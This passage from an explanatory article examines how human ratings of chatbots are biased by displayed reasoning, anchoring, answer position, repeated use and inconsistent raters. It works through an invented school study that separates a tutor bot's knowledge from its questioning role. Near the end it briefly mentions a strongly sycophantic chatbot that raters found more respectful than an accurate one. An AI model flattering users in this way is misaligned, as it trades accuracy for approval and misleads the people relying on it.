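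For five seconds before the suggestion, one group saw a statement that the chatbot aimed to be supportive and non-judgemental. A second group saw a statement that it would rely on expert knowledge, and a third saw no statement. GPT-4o wrote the statements in response to a separate prompt, so they were not a record of how it arrived at its advice.

| Average rating | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking shown |
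|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |

The differences in competence could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), although the paper's introduction lists competence among the perceptions that visible thinking changed. With only about 80 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real effect. The evidence was clearer that supportive thinking raised warmth compared with no thinking, and that expert thinking raised understanding and trust.

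Delay could explain part of both results, because only the groups that saw a statement had the extra five seconds. A fourth group with a blank five-second wait would have separated the effect of the delay from the effect of the statement. But delay can't explain the difference between the two kinds of statement, because both groups waited equally long. People rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49 out of 100 after supportive thinking and 39 after expert thinking.

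Visible thinking can also raise expectations, much as a flattering description of a model does. Some participants wrote that it had led them to expect a more personal or more sophisticated answer than the brief suggestion they got. A chatbot that always displays impressive thinking might lose some of its advantage once people have read a few of its answers, but each participant had only two short exchanges, too few to test this.

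### An example that comes with a score

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or example one sees. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) looked for it in ratings of chatbots in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*. They had 77 crowd raters judge 50 sets of replies to Reddit conversations. Each set contained one reply from each of three language models far weaker than today's. The raters scored readability (whether a reply was fluent and easy to understand) and coherence (whether it fitted the conversation).

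About half the raters also saw the reply from the original Reddit conversation, with a score of 100 for both qualities. Within each half, some raters answered both questions on one screen, and others answered them one at a time.

When both questions were on one screen, the example raised the average readability rating from 65 to 83 and the average coherence rating from 53 to 63. These rises covered about half of the distance to 100 for readability and about a fifth for coherence. When the questions appeared one at a time, the example raised the average of the two ratings by about 8 points, compared with 14 when they appeared together.

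The example generally made raters agree more, as the next table shows. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Questions | Example shown | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | No | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Both on one screen | Yes | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| One at a time | No | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| One at a time | Yes | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Raters who share an anchor may agree because of the anchor, though researchers often treat agreement as a sign of good ratings. If the example had come with a score of 50, the raters might have agreed just as closely on much lower numbers.

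Every rater in the experiment used magnitude estimation, which let them type any number they liked, so the experiment can't show whether the type of scale matters. Santhanam and colleagues recommend this method over the usual five-point scale, partly because earlier research had found it more consistent. When asked which they preferred, 42 raters chose magnitude estimation and 35 the fixed scale.

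The open scale also makes the main result harder to interpret. Raters have little idea what 60 or 90 means on a scale with no top, and the example defined 100 as the level of a human reply. Some of the increase may therefore come from a clearer question. This effect should be smaller on a five-point scale with labelled steps. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the text, because every rater who saw one also saw the other.

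An anchor is most harmful when only some systems' raters see it. Suppose raters would score system A at 60 and system B at 70 without an anchor, and that seeing one moves every score halfway to 100. If raters of both systems see it, the scores become 80 and 85, so B still leads, though by less. If only A's raters see it, A gets 80 and B stays at 70, so A leads instead.

### Left or right, first or second

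Earlier answers can serve as anchors too. In Tix's pilot study, some people wished they had scored the first document lower after they saw the second. Position can matter even when raters see two answers at once. Arena found that voters in some of its battles favoured the answer on the left.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means varying order and position across raters so that neither favours one system. Suppose A wins 60% of votes when its answer is on the left and 52% when it is on the right. If A is always on the left, it appears to lead by about 70 Elo points. If the software puts it on each side half the time, its win rate is

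(60% + 52%) / 2 = 56%

which is a lead of about 42 points. The left side was worth about four percentage points to whichever answer was there.

Counterbalancing removes the advantage of a position but not the votes of people who didn't really compare the answers. If 20% of voters always click on the left and the rest choose A 60% of the time, A wins

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%

The careless votes no longer favour either system, but they make A's lead look smaller than it is.

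When people use two chatbots one after the other, half should start with each. Cox and colleagues varied the order of their two conversation topics in this way. The method works well if coming second has the same effect on both chatbots, say an increase of 0.3 points, because the increase then cancels out. It works less well if one chatbot changes how people see the other:

| | Rated first | Rated second | Average |
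|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Chatbot B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

In this example, A looks better after B, and B looks worse after A. The overall averages differ by 1.5 points, but ratings from people who had used only one chatbot differ by just one point. Readers can't see this if researchers publish only the overall averages. The smaller gap is a better guide to how satisfied customers will be if they use only one of the two, while the larger gap is more relevant to people who try both before choosing.

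Three chatbots can be arranged in six possible orders, and five can be arranged in 120. Researchers can choose an order at random for each person or, for five chatbots, use a set of five orders in which each chatbot appears once in every position.

### Ratings that rise with use

Most of the experiments so far lasted less than an hour, but customers may use a chatbot for months. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a questionnaire about the user, and a third's received no personal information. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot's competence on an 11-point scale.

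Competence ratings rose by about 0.14 points per session across all three groups, and the rate of increase did not clearly differ between them. If the rise was steady, ratings increased by a little over half a point between the first day and the fifth. Akbulut and colleagues report the increase per session as 0.15 standard deviations (d). This standard deviation excludes lasting differences between people, so the figure isn't directly comparable with effects from studies in which each person gave only one rating.

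There are at least three possible reasons for the rise:

- **Practice:** people may have learned to write messages that got better replies.
- **Familiarity:** they may have grown more comfortable with the chatbot and judged the same quality of advice more kindly.
- **Real benefit:** the chatbot may have become more useful to them. People revealed more about themselves from one session to the next, which gave it more to work with, and some may have tried its advice and found that it helped.

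The study's design can't separate these, because everyone used the chatbot repeatedly. Each day also had its own topic, from the values people look for in a relationship to planning a difficult conversation, and the chatbot may have been better at the later topics. It is less likely that participants gave higher marks on everything each day, since their ratings of how appropriately the chatbot behaved stayed flat.

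Researchers could test the effect of repeated use by adding a group that first used the chatbot on the fifth day. If these newcomers rated it lower than experienced users did on the same topic, repeated use would explain the gap. Outsiders could then rate the chatbot's replies to both groups without knowing who had received them. If they found the replies equally good, practice in writing messages would be an unlikely explanation. The remaining explanations would be familiarity or some benefit outside the conversation.

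Ratings can also drift downwards. Over 15 months, visitors to Chatbot Arena grew more likely to vote "both are bad", even for pairs of models that had not changed. A company that compares this month's ratings of a new chatbot with last year's ratings of an old one can't assume that the raters' standards stayed the same.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of the labels developers use to train chatbots don't record a preference. They draw on decades of research into opinion surveys, beginning with a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions later. Many respondents apparently had no settled opinion but gave an answer anyway.

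The paper distinguishes such "non-attitudes" from preferences that people construct on the spot, which depend on whatever they happen to notice, and from errors such as misreading the task. All of these can make a rater inconsistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues propose four ways to check:

- show the same item again later;
- show the same content in different words;
- show the same two answers in the opposite order;
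- ask about several items that involve the same underlying value.

For the first three, consistency is the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same answer. On a 100-point scale, two scores within 15 points can count as the same. A rater choosing at random between two answers would be consistent about half the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first two checks on existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' replies out of 100, they found 44 cases in which the same person had given identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite response to "Hello". They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot.

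These categories depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, so they classed every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude. But the research on anchoring would suggest that a rater may score a plain greeting lower after just reading a livelier one.

The paper's broader figure for PRISM is that about 20% of 683 similar pairs got conflicting scores. This figure is also hard to interpret, because fewer than half of the conflicting pairs had identical replies and some of the others may have deserved different scores.

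The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are, again out of 100. Some pairs of requests differed only in wording. In about 17% of 281 comparisons on such pairs, the same person's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the request.

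### What a filter removes

Removing inconsistent raters in PluriHarms pushed the results towards harm, whereas it would only have made them more precise if the inconsistency were just noise. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the requests.

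Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unreliable answers distort majority labels. But it also means that the filter removes people with more permissive views. Suppose three of five raters think a request is acceptable, and two of those three are inconsistent. Removing those two turns a three-to-two majority for "acceptable" into a two-to-one majority for "harmful", whether their answers were careless or reflected what they really thought.

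The scale could explain part of the pattern. A rater who scores nearly every request between 90 and 100 will rarely score two of them 15 points apart, and so will look consistent even if they give the scores little thought. Someone who uses the middle of the scale has much more room to vary. A filter based on the size of the differences would then favour severe raters even if they were no more careful.

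Some evidence suggests that filtering out inconsistent raters does not disproportionately remove particular groups. Raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. But filtering may still disproportionately remove certain opinions, because inconsistent raters clearly differed from the others in how harmful they found the requests.

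*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews studies that treat disagreement between raters as useful information. In one of these studies, models that kept individual raters' perspectives sometimes did better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight instead of removing them. These raters would keep some influence, but permissive raters would still count for less than severe ones. The paper leaves open whether either method would improve chatbots trained on the results.

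Consistency checks are good at finding people who choose at random or click on the left, but they can't find a bias that a rater applies every time. A person who always votes for the longer answer will choose the same one next week and when the two answers swap places, so they will pass the checks.

### Stress, mood and shared conditions

The same person may also judge differently when stressed, upset or distracted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. Training on their ratings could then make chatbots more comforting than other people would want.

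Their paper offers no data from raters. It sets out a hypothesis, a procedure for auditing models and a plan for a pilot study, with invented numbers to show how large the problem could be. If a share f of votes comes from raters in the altered state, and that state raises a reply's chance of winning by δ (delta), its overall win rate changes from p to

p + f × δ

With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53%, a lead of about 21 Elo points.

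Shared conditions also make a group of raters less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and the correlation between teammates' answers is 0.1, the number of independent raters they are worth is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

A margin of error that treats all 1,000 as independent would be less than a quarter of the correct size. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among the people whose votes train chatbots, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

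The evidence that raters work under such strain is indirect and comes mostly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. A direct test of the hypothesis would need records of what each rater had seen and when, which companies rarely publish. Outsiders can check whether some models are unusually comforting in conversations about distress, but a developer might have designed them that way.

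There is also little evidence about ordinary tiredness, though it is easier to study. The anchoring experiment by Santhanam and colleagues took raters nearly an hour on average, and those who took longer than average generally agreed with each other less. Fatigue is one possible explanation, but raters who found the task confusing may also have worked more slowly, and some groups had only four or five members.

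A better test would repeat a few items at the beginning and end of each session and compare the scores. Showing the items in a different random order to each rater would also keep tiredness from affecting one chatbot more than another, since each would appear about equally often near the end.

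## An evaluation designed to control these biases

Suppose a school is choosing between two history chatbots. Bot A asks students questions and explains the answers, while bot B answers whatever students ask. The school asks researchers to find out whether A knows more than B. The study and all its numbers are invented.

Asking students to rate the two bots would not settle the matter, because A and B differ in both their roles and their language models, and A's model is weaker. Either difference could affect the ratings, and the two effects could cancel out.

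In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes*, Chen, Molnar and colleagues (2025) had 41 university instructors discuss a teaching problem with two chatbots. One mostly asked questions and ran on a version of Llama 2. The other mostly gave suggestions, ran on ChatGPT and wrote about four times as much. 21 instructors preferred the chatbot that gave suggestions and 13 preferred the one that asked questions, but role, model and length could each explain this result. The instructors' accounts of what they had learned didn't match their preferences, as 18 credited the chatbot that asked questions and 13 credited the other.

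### Choosing what to measure

The school first defines "knows more" as the share of questions on the history syllabus that a bot's model answers correctly. Teachers who have never used either bot write a large bank of questions, and the researchers draw 400 at random. The questioner in the 1977 quiz could choose subjects they knew well, but neither bot can do that here.

A knowledgeable bot may still be unhelpful or dull, so the researchers measure those qualities separately:

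| Quality | Measure |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Share of the 400 questions answered correctly |
| Helpfulness | Students' scores on a later test, which they take without a bot |
| Enjoyment | Agreement with "I enjoyed using this chatbot" (1–7) |
| Perceived competence | Competence rating (1–7) |

The evaluation measures knowledge and helpfulness by outcomes that don't depend on the rater's impression. It also includes a competence rating to show how closely impressions follow knowledge.

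Students take the later test alone because a bot that supplies answers can raise their scores without teaching them anything. The 2026 paper *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* describes experiments with the same order, in which participants solved game-based problems with an AI assistant and then similar ones alone.

Ratings of helpfulness are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 US adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct answer and another also saw a standard explanation. A third group got an extra explanation of their own mistakes from a language model. The fourth got questions from the same model to guide them towards the answer.

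The three groups whose feedback included more than the correct answer rated it as clearly more effective, by 0.45 standard deviations, than those who got only the correct answer. Yet together the three groups did not score clearly higher on the final test. A company that collected only ratings would have concluded that the extra help worked.

The guiding questions did seem to help. People who got them scored nine percentage points higher than people who got explanations on problems like the ones they had practised, but no higher on other problems. They also spent nearly twice as long practising, which may account for some of the gain. Because one model wrote both the questions and the personal explanations, a difference between models can't explain the result. But participants rated the feedback, not the chatbot's knowledge, so the experiment doesn't measure the questioner effect.

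### What the model knows and what people achieve with it

Users may fail to get a correct answer from a model that can produce it. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured this gap by turning test questions into conversations. They used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard test for language models, after removing questions with errors.

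Each participant answered some questions alone and nine others with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They could write whatever they liked to the chatbot but couldn't paste in the question. Each correct answer earned them 10 cents. Half the participants had to try each question themselves before using the chatbot, and the other half could use it immediately. The researchers also gave every question to each model 50 times without a person involved.

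The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for people who could use the chatbot at once.

| Subject | Model | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | GPT-4o | 78 | 99 | 92 |
| | Llama | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High school mathematics | GPT-4o | 41 | 85 | 70 |
| | Llama | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 28 | 73 | 52 |
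| | Llama | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 97 | 84 |
| | Llama | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | GPT-4o | 73 | 72 | 79 |
| | Llama | 79 | 49 | 72 |

In mathematics and physics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone. The lead shrank to nine points when people used the models from the start, and to five when people tried the question themselves before using them.

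Users added errors and removed them. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out something important. People also caught mistakes, especially Llama's. These explanations are less certain than the scores, because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations.

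The school's question is about knowledge, so the model's accuracy alone is the right measure. If the school instead wanted to know how well students would do their homework with each bot, it would need to measure the accuracy of students and bot working together, and the weaker model might be nearly as good.

The answer format also affects a model's score. GPT-4o got about 50% of the high school mathematics questions right when it had to reply with a single letter, but 85% when it could write freely. The school should therefore let each model answer in its usual way.

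ChatBench has its own limits. Participants worked through questions they hadn't chosen, and both models are now old. The paper doesn't compare accuracy with competence ratings, so it can't show whether people noticed which model was better.

### Checking facts separately from style

Free-text answers are harder to mark than single-letter ones, so the researchers follow ConSiDERS, the framework in which Elangovan and colleagues recommend checking facts one by one. Its six parts are consistency, scoring criteria, test sets that can distinguish between models, user experience, responsible AI and scalability.

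Suppose a bot writes, "The Bastille fell in July 1789, days after the king dismissed his popular finance minister, Necker." The researchers split this into two claims, one about the date and one about the dismissal. Markers check each claim against a reference without knowing which bot wrote it. An answer counts as correct if it contains the facts the teachers' key requires and no false claims.

The framework's checklist also suggests giving each question to raters as a separate task, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. The school therefore has markers check the facts and students rate enjoyment, with no one doing both. The advice on test sets also applies, because if both models got 98% of the questions right, the question bank would be too easy to show which one knew more.

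However, ConSiDERS is a proposal, and its paper includes no experiment comparing evaluations that follow it with ones that don't. The paper therefore doesn't show how much bias from fluent writing remains when markers see one claim at a time, or whether the improvement justifies the extra work. Splitting an answer into claims also loses some of what makes it good, as Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a good history answer explains how events are connected, which a list of true claims may not do.

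They also propose borrowing methods from recommendation systems, one of which asks people to rate the same item several times and keeps the most neutral rating. This would reduce noise, but it would also pull strong ratings towards the middle of the scale and could make two chatbots look more alike than they are.

### Testing both models in both roles

To separate ability from role, the researchers build four versions of the tutor, with each of two models in an asking role and an answering role. Every session covers ten questions from the bank. In the asking role, the tutor puts them to the student and then explains the answers. In the answering role, the student puts the same ten questions to the tutor. The tutor must give a definite answer in both roles, so its mistakes are exposed.

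The researchers randomly assign 504 students to the four versions, 126 to each. These are the invented mean competence ratings:

| | Answering | Asking |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Weaker model | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The effect of ability is the average for the stronger model minus the average for the weaker one:

(5.1 + 5.8)/2 − (4.4 + 5.1)/2 = 5.45 − 4.75 = 0.70

The effect of role is the average for asking minus the average for answering:

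(5.8 + 5.1)/2 − (5.1 + 4.4)/2 = 5.45 − 4.75 = 0.70

Bot A uses the weaker model and asks questions, while bot B uses the stronger model and answers questions. Both score 5.1, because A's role adds 0.7 points and B's better model adds the same amount. A school that tested only these two bots would conclude that they were equally knowledgeable.

Asking adds 0.7 points to the rating of either model here, but it might help one more than the other, which statisticians call an interaction. If the weaker model had scored 5.5 when asking, asking would have added 1.1 points to its rating, compared with 0.7 for the stronger model. The gap between the models would then be 0.7 points when they answered and only 0.3 when they asked. In that case, the report should give all four means, because a single figure for the effect of asking would be wrong for both models.

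The researchers could also tell half the students that teachers wrote the questions. As in Russell's experiment, this should reduce the effect of role.

The researchers also hide the bots' names, keep waiting times equal and counterbalance the order of any two sessions that a rater compares. All four versions get the same instructions on length and layout, and style control can adjust for any remaining differences. Raters see whole sessions, so they judge a question along with what it led to, as in double-turn labelling. On contested topics such as empire, raters with opposing views read the same session. The researchers plant errors in a few sessions to measure how often raters miss a mistake.

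### How many votes and raters

The researchers also want to know how much the questioner's role affects a bot's share of the votes. A separate group of raters reads pairs of saved sessions, one with the asking version of the bot and one with the answering version, and votes for the bot that seems to know more. When both versions run on the same model, unbiased votes would split evenly. The researchers decide that a 55% win rate for the asking version, equal to about 35 Elo points, is the smallest bias worth detecting.

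Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of independent votes, leaving out ties:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here δ (delta) is the distance from 50%, as a proportion. For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the bias, z₂ is 0.84. So

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.05²) = 7.84 / 0.01 = 784

If each rater votes ten times, the votes are not independent, because someone whom questioners impress will tend to favour them every time. With m votes per rater and a correlation of ρ (rho) between one person's votes, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten votes and a correlation of 0.05,

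784 × (1 + 9 × 0.05) = 784 × 1.45 ≈ 1,137

The researchers therefore need 114 raters. If a fifth of the comparisons end in ties, they need about 1,421 comparisons to get 1,137 decisive votes.

Asking each rater for more votes saves people, but only up to a point:

| Votes per rater | Votes needed | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 10 | 1,137 | 114 |
| 50 | 2,705 | 55 |
| 200 | 8,585 | 43 |

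With 39 raters or fewer, no number of votes would be enough. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found a similar pattern in simulated studies. For the same total number of judgements, the chance of detecting a difference dropped sharply when only a few people supplied them. Yet *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that the most common design at a leading language-technology conference in 2019 used three raters and 100 items, which is usually too few to detect anything but a large effect.

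The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, and the researchers should check it in a pilot. If it is actually 0.10, they would need 149 raters. Lee found that correlation had almost no effect in Chatbot Arena votes, but tested only the correlation between votes on the same prompt, not between votes by the same person.

Lee also suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and using that estimate to calculate the sample size. This is risky because the estimate could be far off. If the asking version wins 56% of 50 votes, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and calculate the sample size from that.

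The competence ratings need their own calculation. If they have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the smallest effect of role that matters is 0.3 points, the total number of students is

N = 4 × (2.8 × 1.2 / 0.3)² ≈ 502

which rounds up to 126 for each version. Detecting an interaction of 0.3 points would take four times as many students, about 2,000.

### One model for all the votes

The researchers analyse all the votes together with an extended Bradley–Terry model. As in style control, the probability that a rater chooses the asking version is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), but here

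s = q + (a − b) + u + v

- **Role:** q is the advantage of asking the questions.
- **System:** a is the strength of the model that asks, and b is the strength of the model that answers.
- **Rater:** u is how much more this rater favours the asking version than the average rater does.
- **Item:** v is how much more this set of ten questions favours the asking version than the average set does.

The software treats u and v as random effects, meaning it estimates how widely raters and question sets vary. *PLURAL* (2026) used this approach for votes on a language model's answers, with random effects for participant, question and country. The researchers can add terms for differences in length and for screen position. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) predicts votes from differences between two responses, and adds a term for order when the judge is an AI.

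Suppose the software estimates q at 0.20 and the stronger model's lead at 0.20. For an average rater and question set, the invented results would be:

| Model that asks | Model that answers | s | Votes for the asking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Stronger | 0.20 | 55% |
| Weaker | Weaker | 0.20 | 55% |
| Stronger | Weaker | 0.40 | 60% |
| Weaker | Stronger | 0.00 | 50% |

The last row is the contest between A and B. With only those votes, the researchers would know that q + (a − b) was zero but could not work out q or a − b separately. The votes would also split evenly if the two models were equal and role had no effect. The researchers need the other three rows to separate role from ability.

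Leaving the rater term out of a statistical model can make a result look much more certain than it is. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared short stories by different language models. In one comparison, GPT-5's stories won 60% of 140 votes against GPT-4o's. If those votes had been independent, the margin of error would have been 52% to 68%, and GPT-5 would have had a clear lead. The paper's statistical model, which had terms for both the rater and the pair of stories, gave a range of 43% to 78%. That range includes an even split and is about as wide as 30 independent votes would give.

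The competence ratings need a similar model, with terms for ability, role, their interaction and the question set. The model has no separate rater term because each student gives only one rating, so a generous student can't be distinguished from one who had an unusually good session.

### When impressions and outcomes disagree

Here are the invented results for the two products:

| Measure | Tutor bot A | Bot B |
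|---|---|---|
| Syllabus questions answered correctly | 62% | 80% |
| Competence rating (1–7) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Share of votes for knowing more | 50% | 50% |
| Later test score, without the bot | 64% | 60% |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.0 |

The answer to the school's question is no, because B knows more. It leads by 18 percentage points on the 400 questions, with a margin of error of about six. This result should come first in the report, because the school chose that measure before seeing any data. Next should come the findings that raters considered the bots equally competent, and that asking questions raised A's rating as much as its weaker model lowered it.

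The later test doesn't show which bot teaches better. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, A's four-point lead has a margin of error of about five points, so A might be anywhere from nine points better to one point worse. Nor does the test show that the bots taught equally well, since, as Lee stresses, failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there isn't one.

Averaging the measures into one score would hide these differences, and an evaluator could make either chatbot win by giving enough weight to enjoyment, which favours A, or to knowledge, which favours B. The more accurate, objective chatbot that Naveed and Fain tested, for example, scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. A developer needs separate results for accuracy and respect, because people may stop using an accurate chatbot that seems disrespectful.

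A disagreement can also mean that the outcome measure is wrong. The teachers' key may contain mistakes, or the questions may cover dates while raters gave A credit for explaining causes well. The researchers should recheck a sample of the marking and read the sessions in which ratings and accuracy differ most. If they find a problem, they should report both the original and corrected results.

Registering the plan in advance makes it harder to choose whichever measure gives the preferred result. Asher and colleagues did this, and their registered prediction that guiding questions would not improve learning was wrong.

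### What the design costs

The sessions are artificial. Students ask B questions that the researchers chose, whereas in real use they would ask about whatever confused them. Two of the four versions also put a model in a role that its developer may not have intended. If the researchers give the stronger model poor instructions for tutoring, they will underestimate how good a tutor it could be.

The study also needs many people. A crossed design is efficient for the main effects, because every student's rating helps to estimate the effects of both ability and role. But only half the students use the actual products, so a direct comparison of A and B is less precise than if everyone had used one of them. Repeated votes add 45% to the number of votes, and testing for an interaction could require four times as many students.

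AI judges would be cheaper than human raters but might give different results. In the short-story experiment, the AI judge preferred the reasoning models' stories in 98% of pairs, while people gave those stories only 55% of their votes. Simulated users look more promising for outcome measures. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants, using the real conversations. On new questions, the correlation between its accuracy and real people's was about 0.64, compared with about 0.40 before training, when it made too few of the mistakes people make. That may be enough for a first look at a new bot, but not for a close comparison.

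Finally, the controls can remove something users value. Being asked questions made the fencing lessons more interesting and less frustrating, and probably helped people learn. A school that wants to know which model knows more should remove the advantage a model gains by asking questions, but a school choosing a tutor should keep it, because asking good questions is part of a tutor's job.

A school that only wants to know which model knows more history can skip the students and raters and mark both models' answers to the 400 questions. The crossed design is worth running when someone plans to rely on ratings and needs to know how far a bot's role distorts them.
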